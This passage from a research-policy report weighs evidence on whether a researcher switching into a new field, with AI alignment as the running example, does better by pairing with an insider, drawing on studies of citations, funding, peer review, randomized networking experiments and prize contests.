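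Lin and colleagues also found that papers that cited more fields were less likely to be disruptive. All-generalist teams kept their advantage among papers that cited the same number of fields. Lin and colleagues therefore doubt that generalists do well by combining more knowledge, and suggest that generalists do well because they keep replacing what they know. If they are right, a funder should worry about a mathematician who plans to apply her geometry to alignment and leave everything else to her partner.

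But disruption isn't the same as value, and whether generalists or specialists do better may depend on how fast a field is changing. Alnor describes a study by Teodoridis and colleagues of mathematicians before and after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly brought a lot of new mathematics to the West. Generalists did better before the collapse and specialists after it, perhaps because specialists could use the new results more quickly. Alignment also changes fast, so an insider who follows one part of it closely may be more useful than one who knows a little about everything.

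### Could an AI model replace the insider?

A researcher who enters a new field can now ask an AI model many of the questions she would once have asked a colleague. The model can explain the vocabulary, find relevant papers and write code. If this replaces part of what an insider provides, results from inventors who worked before 2002 may overstate the value of a partner today.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, studied how 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, have worked since large language models became widely available at the end of 2022. In 2022, 30.4% of them published in a field that was new to them. By 2025 the share was 35.5%, almost a quarter higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. Their average pivot size also rose, from 0.226 to 0.242. (Zheng and colleagues calculate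 pivot size from fields instead of journals, so these numbers are lower than those of Hill and colleagues.) The rise was largest among scientists with long careers (from 0.223 to 0.256), who seem to have become more willing to change field, while junior scientists' pivots hardly changed.

The share of papers with at least one cross-field collaborator rose from 70.1% in 2022 to 76.0% in 2025. If AI models were simply replacing insiders, this share should have fallen.

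However, some scientists who seem to use AI heavily may now be crossing fields with an AI model where they would once have needed a colleague. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each scientist's recent writing resembled the output of a language model, then compared scientists who showed the strongest signs of AI use with those who showed almost none. In both groups, scientists whose collaborators came from more varied fields also did more varied work. But the link was weaker among the heavy users, and it weakened further after 2022.

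This is weak evidence, because the link was already weaker among the same scientists before 2022, when few people used these models. These scientists also worked in more fields to begin with. AI may have helped adventurous scientists become more adventurous, or they may have become so without it. Zheng and colleagues say they can't identify the cause. They also don't measure the papers' quality, and a rise in pivots is not a success if the new papers fail as often as the old ones did.

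An AI model should help most with the part of an insider's knowledge that is in print. Arts and Fleming's result about scientific literature suggests that this part matters, and a model can make a large literature much easier to use. It is less clear how a model would acquire the knowledge that insiders have never published. A model also can't vouch for the mathematician to a funder who wants to hear from someone he trusts. Zheng and colleagues' data end in 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since, so their results are a poor guide to how well a newcomer could now judge which ideas are worth pursuing if a model critiqued them.

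Pairing can remain just as worthwhile as AI models improve. In the earlier example, a switcher alone produced 0.4 units of research a year and pairing took 30% of the insider's time, so the joint work had to produce more than 0.7 units. If an AI model raises the switcher's solo output to 0.6 units, that threshold rises to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and pairing is harder to justify. But if the model also answers routine questions, so that the switcher needs only 10% of the insider's time, the threshold falls back to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The insider could then divide the hour or two she has each day for newcomers among several of them, answering only the questions their AI models can't.

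## How interdisciplinary work fares in citations, output and funding

An expert in the new field could help a researcher who switches into it do better research, or help the same research get a better hearing. Which is worth more depends on why unfamiliar work does badly. People who combine fields may suffer a quality penalty, meaning that they do worse research, or less of it, because combining fields is hard. Or their research may be as good as anyone's but suffer a reception penalty because reviewers misjudge it or the right readers never see it.

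Studies of interdisciplinary research rarely look at people who have just changed field, so they are more relevant to the kind of work the mathematician might do in alignment than to her position as a newcomer.

### Winning grants

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian grant programme over five years, including those that failed. Applicants choose from 1,238 research codes and give each chosen code a percentage. The codes form a hierarchy. For example, one code for the study of evolutionary trees belongs to evolutionary biology, which belongs to biological sciences.

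Bromham and colleagues treat these codes like species. Ecologists have a measure that scores a nature reserve as more diverse if its species are distantly related and evenly represented. Applied to a proposal's codes, it gives an interdisciplinary distance between 0 and 1. For a proposal with two codes, the measure comes down to

distance = 4p(1 − p)(1 − c)

Here p is the first code's share of the proposal and c is the fraction of the tree's depth the two codes have in common. A proposal split evenly between two unrelated codes scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. A 90–10 split between them scores 0.36. An even split between two codes that have half the tree's depth in common scores 0.5.

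Bromham and colleagues' fitted line implies a 20.5% chance of funding at a distance of 0 and 14.7% at a distance of 1. The chance fell with distance in nearly every field, so the result doesn't come from strong fields teaming up with weak ones. It also held when the researchers accounted for the applicants' institutions.

Bromham and colleagues found that each additional investigator raised a proposal's chance of funding by only about half a percentage point, so it would take more than a dozen extra investigators to offset the effect of the largest distance between fields. They didn't record the investigators' fields, so their study doesn't test whether including experts in the new field helps.

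The score also depends on the proposal, not on the applicant's background. If the mathematician submits a proposal entirely about machine learning, it scores 0, even though she has never trained a neural network. She would face the penalty only if she proposed to combine machine learning with geometry.

A British study seems to find the opposite. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) examined 44,419 grants from the UK's seven research councils, each covering its own group of disciplines. It compared researchers who had won grants from at least two councils with those who had won grants from only one. It matched 709 pairs with similar funding, publications and citations up to 2010, then followed them until 2018. The researchers with grants from more than one council went on to win more and larger grants.

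Both results can be true, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. Suppose one researcher submits ten proposals with a 15% chance each, and another submits six with a 20% chance each. On average, the first would win 1.5 grants and the second 1.2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers become better at attracting money.

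Another way to reconcile the two studies is that a researcher with some standing in two fields has more places to apply, and can do so without asking a panel to judge an unusual combination. For example, a chemist who wins one grant for ordinary chemistry and another for ordinary medical research has been funded by two councils, but each proposal might score 0 on the Australian measure.

Sun and colleagues' result also depends on who counts as interdisciplinary. Their interdisciplinary group contains only people who have won funding from a second council, so a chemist who applies to a medical council and fails still counts as a specialist. The mathematician would join the group only after a funder in her new field had accepted her. The study is therefore encouraging about where she might end up if she switches successfully, but it has little bearing on her first application in the new field.

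### How reviewers judge unfamiliar work

Bromham and colleagues couldn't tell whether panels misjudge interdisciplinary proposals or whether the proposals are weaker. Some evidence suggests that panels are partly responsible. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) describes a study by Seeber and colleagues in which the penalty for interdisciplinary proposals was smaller when a funder did not use panels organized by discipline.

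Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested the role of reviewers more directly. They ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals closer to their own expertise.

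Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals on subjects they knew. Because evaluators were assigned at random and a proposal is equally good whoever reads it, the difference must come from the evaluators. The finding that highly novel proposals got low scores is much weaker, because novelty can't be assigned at random and those proposals may have deserved their scores.

The experts may have been fair and seen faults that others missed. If so, a funder who sends the mathematician's proposal to geometers will get reviewers who score its alignment content too highly, and an insider partner could find the faults before the proposal is submitted. Or experts may be harder to impress on their own subject, and the insider might then talk the mathematician out of a good idea.

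Xiang and colleagues studied peer-review decisions on 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals, mostly in the physical sciences, between 2018 and 2022. They used each manuscript's title and abstract to measure how interdisciplinary its topic was, and the fields of the works it cited to measure how interdisciplinary its references were.

A manuscript whose topic was one standard deviation more interdisciplinary was 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while the same increase for its references was associated with a 0.9 point higher chance of acceptance. Both differences are small, since the journals accepted a little over half of these manuscripts. They were about twice as large when Xiang and colleagues included both measures in the same model.

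In Xiang and colleagues' regression, the penalty for interdisciplinary topics shrinks as the references become more interdisciplinary. A little over half of the penalty remains when the references are one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than average, and it disappears only at about 2.3 standard deviations, which few manuscripts reach. This supports a weaker claim than the one they make, that interdisciplinary topics face no penalty when the references are also highly interdisciplinary.

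The penalty for broad topics probably reflects how manuscripts are received more than how good they are. At journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better outcomes. If manuscripts on broad topics were worse, they should have done badly there too. However, authors may send their best interdisciplinary work to those journals. The data also leave out manuscripts that never appeared in a public database of research, which probably include many of the worst failures.

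Novelty may help papers but hurt proposals. Xiang and colleagues mention work by Teplitskiy and others that found more novel manuscripts did better at journals, whereas evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' competition gave novel proposals lower scores. This may be because reviewers doubt that an unusual idea will work, and a finished paper can show them that it did. If so, a funder could give the mathematician a small grant to get a first result, then ask reviewers to judge that result instead of a plan.

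Fini reports in *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* that colleagues penalize interdisciplinary scientists more heavily the better those scientists perform, because they see high performers as a threat to the status quo. If evaluators were only marking down weak work, the best performers should be penalized least. This is a good reason to think that some of the penalty comes from how colleagues receive the work rather than from its quality. It also suggests that an eminent mathematician recruited to a new field could meet more resistance from reviewers than an unknown one.

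### Citations take time

Several studies find that papers drawing on distant fields attract more citations. Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, studied 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers published between 2000 and 2012. For each pair of subdisciplines that appear together in reference lists, they calculated how often papers citing both were themselves cited, relative to other papers from the same subdiscipline and year. Papers citing the closest pairs received 1.26 times the expected number of citations, while those citing the most distant pairs received 1.72 times. In electrical engineering and computer science, the figure rose with distance from 1.25 to 2.46, though not steadily.

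These averages give a lot of weight to papers that cite many subdisciplines, because a paper that cites two contributes to one pair, while a paper that cites ten contributes to 45. Such papers also tend to have longer reference lists, which are associated with more citations for other reasons. The median hardly changed across the four most distant groups of pairs, so a few very highly cited pairs account for most of the rise in the average in that range.

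Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, made a more careful comparison. Using 646,669 articles from 2001, they compared articles that were in the same journal and had the same number of authors, pages and references. They also divided interdisciplinarity into three parts: variety (how many fields an article cites), balance (how evenly it cites them) and disparity (how different the fields are from each other). The table shows the change in citations associated with a rise of one standard deviation in each.

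| | Citations over 3 years | Citations over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Balance | No clear change | −2.5% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

Articles that combined very different fields attracted fewer citations at first and more later. Their content didn't change, so the early shortfall probably reflects how readers received them. The pivot penalty, however, doesn't fade as citations accumulate.

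The result for balance is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that research driven equally by two disciplines may fail more often, or that people trained in one discipline may not recognize its value. The evidence also weakens when they consider all three parts together. But the result fits Uzzi and colleagues' finding that successful papers mostly combine familiar sources and add a few unusual ones. A mathematician and an alignment researcher may do better with a paper that clearly belongs to one field and borrows from the other.

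Other studies disagree about the effect of distance between fields. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* also found that variety, balance and disparity can have opposite effects. Sun and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that only combinations of neighbouring fields gain recognition, but Larivière and colleagues found the reverse.

The evidence about co-authors is less favourable to pairing. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* examined team members' previous work and found that teams had less impact when their expertise was more evenly spread across topics and when those topics were further apart. A geometer and an alignment researcher would probably score highly on both measures. The study compares mixed teams with teams that share a focus, so it is relevant to a funder who could hire a second alignment researcher instead of the geometer,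 but it doesn't show that the geometer would do better alone.

#### Young physicists and psychologists

*Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* applied similar measures to researchers instead of papers, based on the fields they published in during the six years after their doctorates. The sample contained 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists at American universities. The table shows roughly how citations changed with a rise of one standard deviation in each measure, for researchers with the same number of articles.

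| | Physicists | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | +8% | +51% |
| Balance | −29% | −28% |
| Disparity | No clear change | −10% |
| Novelty | +9% | +3% |

The study's results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes interdisciplinary research as beneficial in physics and harmful in psychology. Variety was associated with a much larger gain in psychology than in physics, and balance with about the same loss in both fields. Disparity was associated with a loss in psychology, as the abstract suggests, but made no clear difference in physics. The results for variety also changed when the researchers used a different career length.

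The most consistent result is that researchers who spread their papers evenly over several fields had fewer citations than those who had one main field and sometimes published elsewhere. This is a reason to be wary of letting the mathematician divide her time equally between geometry and alignment. However, the study counted citations for only three years after each paper, which is when Wang and colleagues found that distant combinations look worst. An eminent mathematician also doesn't have to establish a reputation the way a new graduate does.

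### Fewer papers

In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015), the draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists at American research centres and about 32,000 of their papers. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by how many fields its references covered, how evenly, and how different those fields were. A scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity had 24 papers and 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. But scientists who publish less also miss out on the citations that more papers would have brought. When Leahey and colleagues included this indirect loss, the overall association between interdisciplinarity and citations became slightly negative.

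Across whole careers, a rise of 0.1 in interdisciplinarity was associated with about 7.7% fewer papers, compared with only about 1.4% fewer between the more and less interdisciplinary years of the same scientist. Much of the difference between careers may therefore come from differences between people. However, the yearly comparison probably misses some of the loss of output, since a scientist may spend two years learning a subject before any paper appears.

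When Leahey and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the same rise of 0.1 was associated with a larger drop in output, about 9.9% fewer papers. This matters for pairing because a full count leaves out the partner's time. If a mathematician and an alignment researcher write one paper together, a full count adds one paper to each person's record, although the funder has paid two people for it.

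#### Where the time goes

Leahey and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were responsible for the lower output and found few. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. Among working papers by scientists in the sample, those eventually published were slightly more interdisciplinary than those that were not. Leahey concludes in a later summary, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (2017), that the main difficulty comes earlier, when people plan, coordinate and carry out the research.

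This is plausible, though the evidence for ruling out reviewers as the cause is thin. Review times for published articles don't show how many others the journals rejected, and Xiang and colleagues, who had data on rejections, found a small penalty for interdisciplinary topics. But a penalty of one or two percentage points in acceptance would not explain much of the lost output.

In a survey, scientists described the collaboration behind their most recent joint paper. Those who had written more interdisciplinary papers reported less clear and more difficult communication, and more trouble generating ideas. The survey had only 68 usable responses, and none of these differences quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

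The loss of output was smaller among people who had written together before, which is the best sign that coordination is the problem. This complicates the case for moving an insider to another newcomer after one project, which a funder might base on Zhang and colleagues' finding that newcomers to the research facilities they studied gained most from staff on their first projects. A switcher may learn most during the first joint paper, but that may also be when the partnership reduces output most, and each new pair must learn to communicate from scratch.

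Leahey and colleagues also found that scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields were more productive, unlike those who combined fields within a paper. They take this as evidence that combining ideas slows people down. But scientists who write more papers have more chances to publish in different fields, so high output may be the cause of the variety rather than its result. The productivity penalty seemed to be absent in fields that are already highly interdisciplinary. Alignment draws on several disciplines, so its researchers may be used to explaining their terms to outsiders.

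The penalty was slightly larger for older scientists. Leahey and colleagues call the difference very small, but they estimated it per year of professional age. Over 30 years, it would add up to a further drop of about 3.6% in the number of papers for a 0.1 rise in interdisciplinarity.

There is a little direct evidence about established researchers who learn a new field. Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* discusses 18 scholars with tenure in one field who received formal training in another through fellowships from the Mellon Foundation, a philanthropic funder. They reported difficulty both in producing interdisciplinary work and in having it evaluated. One fellow said that getting from an idea to a finished article took longer because it meant thinking through the concerns of two disciplines. The scholars had these difficulties even though they had secure jobs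 and a funder that wanted them to cross fields.

#### Depth and breadth

More recent evidence suggests that inexperience in the new field holds switchers back, and that their broad interests do them little harm. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, picked one established author at random from each of 959 papers. They measured depth by how much the author had recently published in the paper's subfield, and breadth by how varied her recent topics were.

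An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with about 8.2% more citations (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 14.9%). The 8.2% is the change in one plus a citation score that adjusts for field and year. For breadth, the estimate was 1.8% (−4.7% to 8.8%), so breadth may have no effect, or may help or hurt a little. There was no sign that the link between depth and citations was stronger for people who also had breadth.

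A mathematician who is new to alignment has breadth but no depth, and a partner could supply the depth. But Nee and colleagues measured only one author of each paper. If they picked the mathematician from a joint paper, she would count as lacking depth even if her partner had 15 years of experience. Their results therefore can't show whether a team needs one deep expert or whether every author benefits from depth. The results also don't show that depth attracts citations, since researchers may stay longest in subfields where they are doing well.

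### Which penalties an insider could reduce

An insider should be able to reduce the penalties in how the work is received. She can suggest a title and abstract that present the geometry as an answer to a question alignment researchers already ask, while leaving the references broad. Xiang and colleagues recommend much the same strategy for journals that cover one discipline. The insider can also suggest which journal or conference to try, and tell colleagues that the paper is worth reading. This takes hours or days, like writing the recommendation letters that seemed to help applicants to PhD programmes, and doesn't require a long partnership.

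The insider can help less when a reviewer objects to novelty itself. She might persuade the mathematician to make the proposal less novel. That would improve its chances, but it could also remove the reason for recruiting her.

Sustained pairing could be worthwhile for reducing the quality penalties. An insider can save the mathematician months of reading, tell her that an approach has already failed, and supply the depth that Nee and colleagues found valuable. But pairing also adds to one of these penalties, because the two must spend time making themselves understood. None of the studies of output separates the time people lose learning a new field from the time they lose working with someone from another field. A partner should help if most of that time goes to learning, but if most of it goes to talking, the mathematician might do better to learn the field herself and consult an insider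 occasionally.

A senior recruit paid by a philanthropic funder or a company avoids some of the penalties for interdisciplinary work, because she doesn't need tenure or approval from a research council's disciplinary panel. A rejected paper also does her less harm, because alignment researchers can still read it online.

Her funder still has to decide whether her proposal is good, and will probably ask alignment researchers to review it. Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that they will be stricter than reviewers from more distant fields. At a company, she may instead be judged by whether colleagues will use her ideas in their own work. Private funding doesn't make those colleagues more likely to understand a geometric argument, so an insider who can explain it is still useful.

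Even a well-funded researcher who changes field faces almost all of the quality penalties. A large salary doesn't shorten the time she needs to learn the subject, and extending her grant doesn't lengthen her career. Her funder can pay for more of an expert's time in the new field, if there are experts available to hire.

A private funder can also bring back a reception penalty by judging her too early. If it relies on citations to decide after three years whether to renew her grant, papers that combine distant fields will look worse than they eventually turn out to be. Alignment changes too quickly to wait 13 years. The funder could instead pay a few experts, including at least one who has not worked with her or her partner, to read the papers closely after three years.

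## Field experiments and programmes that bring outsiders and insiders together

Researchers choose their own partners, often because one of them already has a promising idea, so it is hard to tell from publication records what a partner contributes. An experiment that assigned partners at random could show this. An experiment at Harvard randomized only who met whom, but researchers then tracked the participants' papers for six years.

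### Random meetings at Harvard

In 2012, Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals offered up to fifteen grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of imaging technology, such as magnetic resonance scanners. Such work needs people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, and few researchers know both well. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, turned the application process into an experiment. (Boudreau also led the experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.)

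Anyone who wanted a grant had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned the 402 participants to twelve rooms, four each night, with 28 to 43 people in each. Every participant had a poster describing a medical problem and what they needed to solve it. For 45 minutes half the people in a room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information and differed only in the conversations they had had.

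Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 applied for a grant together (0.28%), compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms (0.17%). The increase is about 70%, though Boudreau and colleagues give 75% because they use rounded figures. This estimate is very uncertain. They report a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but their main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, which implies a 95% interval that just includes zero.

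Judging by the rate among the other pairs, about eleven of the pairs who shared a room would have applied together anyway, so the meetings produced about eight extra partnerships. According to a presentation of the results published by the Innovation Growth Lab, the effect depends on a small number of partnerships. Participants spent a total of about 600 hours in the rooms, or 75 hours for each extra partnership. That time is worthwhile if the partnerships last for years, but less so if they replace equally good ones. Some may well have done so, since two-thirds of the applications included only one person from the events, who must have applied with colleagues who weren't there.

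#### Who found a partner

The meetings helped only people who already had something in common. The table divides the pairs by whether their proposed problems were in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. Its totals are approximate because they are based on the percentages that Boudreau and colleagues report.

| | Shared a room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of 820 applied together (1.3%) | 9 of 2,380 (0.4%) |
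| Different clinical areas | 8 of 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of 17,590 (0.14%) |

Pairs from different areas were no more likely to apply together if they had shared a room, so all of the extra partnerships came from pairs in the same area. (The paper gives 0.94% where the table has 1.3%, but this seems to be the size of the increase rather than the rate itself.)

Two people in the same clinical area could have different skills. One might be an expert in brain scans and the other a neurologist who treats patients. Sharing a room helped pairs of an imaging expert and a clinician no more than it helped other pairs. Two imaging experts were more likely to apply together than an imaging expert and a clinician, even though the grants were meant to combine imaging and clinical knowledge.

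This is discouraging for a funder who hopes to find the mathematician a partner by inviting her to an alignment conference. She would be most likely to work with someone who already uses geometry, and that person probably needs a geometer less than anyone else there. But common ground has some value, because it helps two people use each other's ideas.

Having written a paper together before raised a pair's chance of applying jointly by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room, although only about 40 pairs had co-authored before. Scientists who change field usually have no former co-authors in the new one.

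Boudreau and colleagues found no clear difference in reviewers' scores between applications from pairs who had shared a room and other applications. But only 18 applications came from such pairs, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Six years later

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the same participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. It also used data from electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within about a metre. Some badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs.

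Many people who shared a room never spoke. The correlations that Lane and colleagues report imply that about 17% of pairs in the same room talked for at least a minute, compared with about 5% of pairs in different rooms, who could meet during the break. People choose whom to talk to, so simply comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't would be misleading. Lane and colleagues instead used the random rooms to estimate the effect of talking:

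effect of talking = effect of sharing a room / increase in the chance of talking

If sharing a room added 0.06 joint papers per pair and raised the chance of talking by 12 percentage points, each conversation would add 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5 papers. This assumes that sharing a room affects people's work only if they talk.

On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers two people wrote together, but Lane and colleagues emphasize differences between pairs. They estimate that talking led to 1.17 more joint papers among pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 2.56) and 0.98 fewer among pairs from the same area. Talking made almost no difference to the 85.5% of pairs whose areas did not overlap.

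This seems to mean that the best partner is neither too similar nor too different, which is plausible, but the evidence is very thin. Two people's areas could partly overlap only if at least one of them had proposed a problem that covered two areas, and only about 13 of the 306 people had. Partly overlapping pairs made up 1.9% of the total, or about 300 pairs. About 80 of these would have shared a room, and at the average rate about 13 of those would have talked, which is too few to guide a funder's choice of partners.

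The fall among pairs from the same area is also doubtful. Lane and colleagues suggest that people found better partners elsewhere and moved their effort to them, but a few very productive partnerships could produce the same result by chance. The average number of joint papers per pair was only 0.031, with a standard deviation of about 1, which implies that the average joint paper came from a pair who wrote more than 30 together. If there were five such pairs from the same area, and the two members of each pair happened to be in different rooms, they would add 150 papers to a group of about 1,460 pairs. That is 0.10 per pair, which is most of the measured gap of 0.127, and it would happen about one time in five. Lane and colleagues found that pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms had published together at similar rates before the event. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few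 prolific pairs make that check imprecise too.

#### Ideas without partnerships

People may have learned from each other without becoming partners. Librarians label biomedical papers with standard keywords, and Lane and colleagues counted a keyword as transferred if it was on one person's papers before the event and first appeared on the other's afterwards. Among pairs who already shared between 3 and 11 keywords, talking raised the transferred share of later keywords from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new keywords per person, roughly the number on one paper. Pairs who shared fewer or more keywords showed no clear gain.

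This result is based on more people, because about a third of all pairs fell into the middle group. It suggests that a newcomer should learn some of the field's vocabulary before meeting its researchers, or she may not get much from the conversation. But a keyword shows only that a paper touched on a subject. After meeting the mathematician, an alignment researcher might mention geometry in a paper without using any of her ideas.

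#### From meetings to partnerships

These experiments test whether people find each other, not whether they do better work together. In principle, one could estimate how partnership affects research. This would mean dividing the effect of sharing a room on people's research by its effect on their chance of becoming partners. But sharing a room created only about eight partnerships, so any estimate would be extremely imprecise. The method would also fail if a conversation gave someone an idea that she then pursued alone, because sharing the room would have affected her work without creating a partnership.

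The later papers hint at which partnerships lasted. Pairs from the same clinical area who had applied for a grant together wrote about 3.7 more joint papers than pairs who had not. For pairs from different areas, the figure was about 1.3. Only about 30 pairs had applied together, and the difference could be due to chance. People who apply for a grant together may also have been planning to work together anyway.

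Boudreau and colleagues call their setting a best case for finding partners, since everyone worked for the same university system and could compete for funding. Even there, researchers who met for 90 minutes rarely became partners. If the mathematician needs an insider, the funder will probably have to look for one.

### Outsiders who work alone

An insider can also help an outsider without working with her, by writing down a problem for her to solve and judging her answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. The companies' own scientists had already tried to solve most of these problems, some for years.

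For each problem, the company's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote two or three pages explaining the problem, how the company would judge solutions, and the prize, which averaged about $30,000. Up to 80,000 people had registered on the site, and any of them could enter. Entrants didn't know who else was competing, and the company didn't know who had written the solutions. Of the entrants who answered a survey, about 11% had worked in a team, and about 80% said they had consulted nobody apart from any teammates.

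The companies judged 49 of the 166 problems solved, or 29.5%, which is impressive for problems that specialists had failed to solve. One company had consulted experts inside and outside the firm about an unexplained finding in a toxicology study. A protein crystallographer, who studies the structure of proteins, explained it with methods common in her field. Another company wanted a way to deliver a food-grade polymer and received four different winning solutions, from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

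#### Did distance help?

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants to rate how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They estimate that each additional point raised the chance of winning by 3.3%, after adjusting for factors such as hours worked.

The evidence for this is weaker than the examples suggest. Only 39 of the 320 people in the survey analysis had won, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out those who had worked in teams. Entrants also rated how far the problem was from their own field after they knew whether they had won, and winners may have overstated the distance because they liked to think they had solved a problem far outside their field. The average rating was only 2.9, so most people were working on problems fairly close to their own field.

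Self-selection matters even more. About 240 people opened the average problem, and ten sent in a solution. Those who saw no way to solve it presumably didn't try. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their solutions at least partly on something that they or others had already developed. The crystallographer succeeded because the problem happened to suit her methods, and a crystallographer picked at random by the company might have been useless. Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly warn against assuming that experts from the most distant fields would do best.

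A company that posts a problem can wait for someone with the right methods, but a funder who recruits one mathematician has only her methods to draw on. This suggests that the funder should show her many alignment problems and let her choose one she already has some idea how to solve. This approach also fits Shi and Evans's finding that expeditions, in which researchers from one field take on problems in a distant one, often succeed.

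#### What the insider does

The insider spends her time stating the problem and judging the answers. She can't steer the outsider towards her own methods, because the two never speak, but she still decides which problem is worth solving. The arrangement keeps her judgement, which is much of what the theory suggested an insider contributes, and avoids most of the work of coordinating.

Most of the outsiders' work is unpaid. The 166 problems drew about 1,640 solutions, and 75 of these, or about one in 22, won prizes. In the survey, winners had spent 112 hours on average and others about 33. If those figures hold for all the solutions, outsiders spent about 1,240 hours, or seven months of full-time work, for each problem that a company judged solved. The extra hours don't cost the company anything, because it pays only the winners. But a funder who cares about science as a whole should count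 the hours that the losers could have spent on something else.

The method also depends on being able to say in advance what would count as a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani give the example of the prize the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, thought only astronomy could solve the problem, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with a better clock. Parliament had specified how accurate a solution had to be but not how it should work, so an outsider's solution could qualify even if the leading expert had expected something else.

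Some alignment problems have this form. An alignment researcher could ask whether a method for overseeing AI systems always catches a certain kind of error under stated assumptions, and a mathematician could answer with a proof. This is close to Geoffrey Irving's proposal that alignment researchers write down their problems in the languages of other disciplines. But if the assumptions don't describe real systems, the proof may be of little use, and someone will have to change the question. With a prize, that means starting a new contest, while two people who work together can do it in a conversation.

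### Coordination costs in funded projects

Leahey and colleagues suspected that scientists who combine fields publish less because planning and coordination take up their time. Two studies of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation suggest that working in different places is a bigger problem than coming from different disciplines.

In *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2003) examined 62 projects from a single funding programme. Projects with lead investigators from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects with lead investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer. Bringing people together in person reduced the problem slightly.

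Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. Investigators reported better outcomes, including new knowledge, new tools and trained students, on projects that did more to coordinate their work. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators seemed especially useful. Projects with more universities tended to do less of this coordination and to have fewer good outcomes.

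The first study is good news for pairing the mathematician with an alignment researcher, provided they work in the same building. But it may understate how hard it is to mix disciplines. Bromham and colleagues found that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to win funding, so the funded ones may be better than average, which would hide some of the difficulty. The number of disciplines is also a crude measure of how different the fields are, because a project that combines computer science with electrical engineering counts the same as one that combines computer science with anthropology.

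Investigators were also reporting on their own projects, so those whose projects succeeded may remember them as well organized, and those whose projects failed may blame poor communication. This could explain part of the link between coordination and success. It is less likely to explain why projects with more universities did worse, since people don't misremember how many universities took part. However, all of these projects began before good video calls were common, so distance probably matters less now.

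These losses are differences in reported outcomes, not hours, so the funder can't use them to determine whether working with the mathematician would take 10% or 30% of an insider's time. Whether it was 10% or 30% made a large difference in the earlier calculations.

#### Where the trouble comes from

*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists ways that distance hinders collaboration. People at different sites have fewer informal conversations and know less about what the others are doing. They also misunderstand each other more, wait longer for each other and get distracted by local demands. An alignment researcher in another city may put off answering the mathematician's question because a colleague down the corridor has a more urgent one.

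Institutions can also have different rules about careers. Cummings's examples are which journals count as the best, how authors share credit and what leads to promotion. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, whereas in machine learning the first author usually gets most of the credit. If the mathematician's surname comes late in the alphabet and nobody explains the convention, alignment researchers may assume that she did little of the work. The two should spend an hour at the start agreeing on where to publish and how to order their names, which could prevent a serious quarrel.

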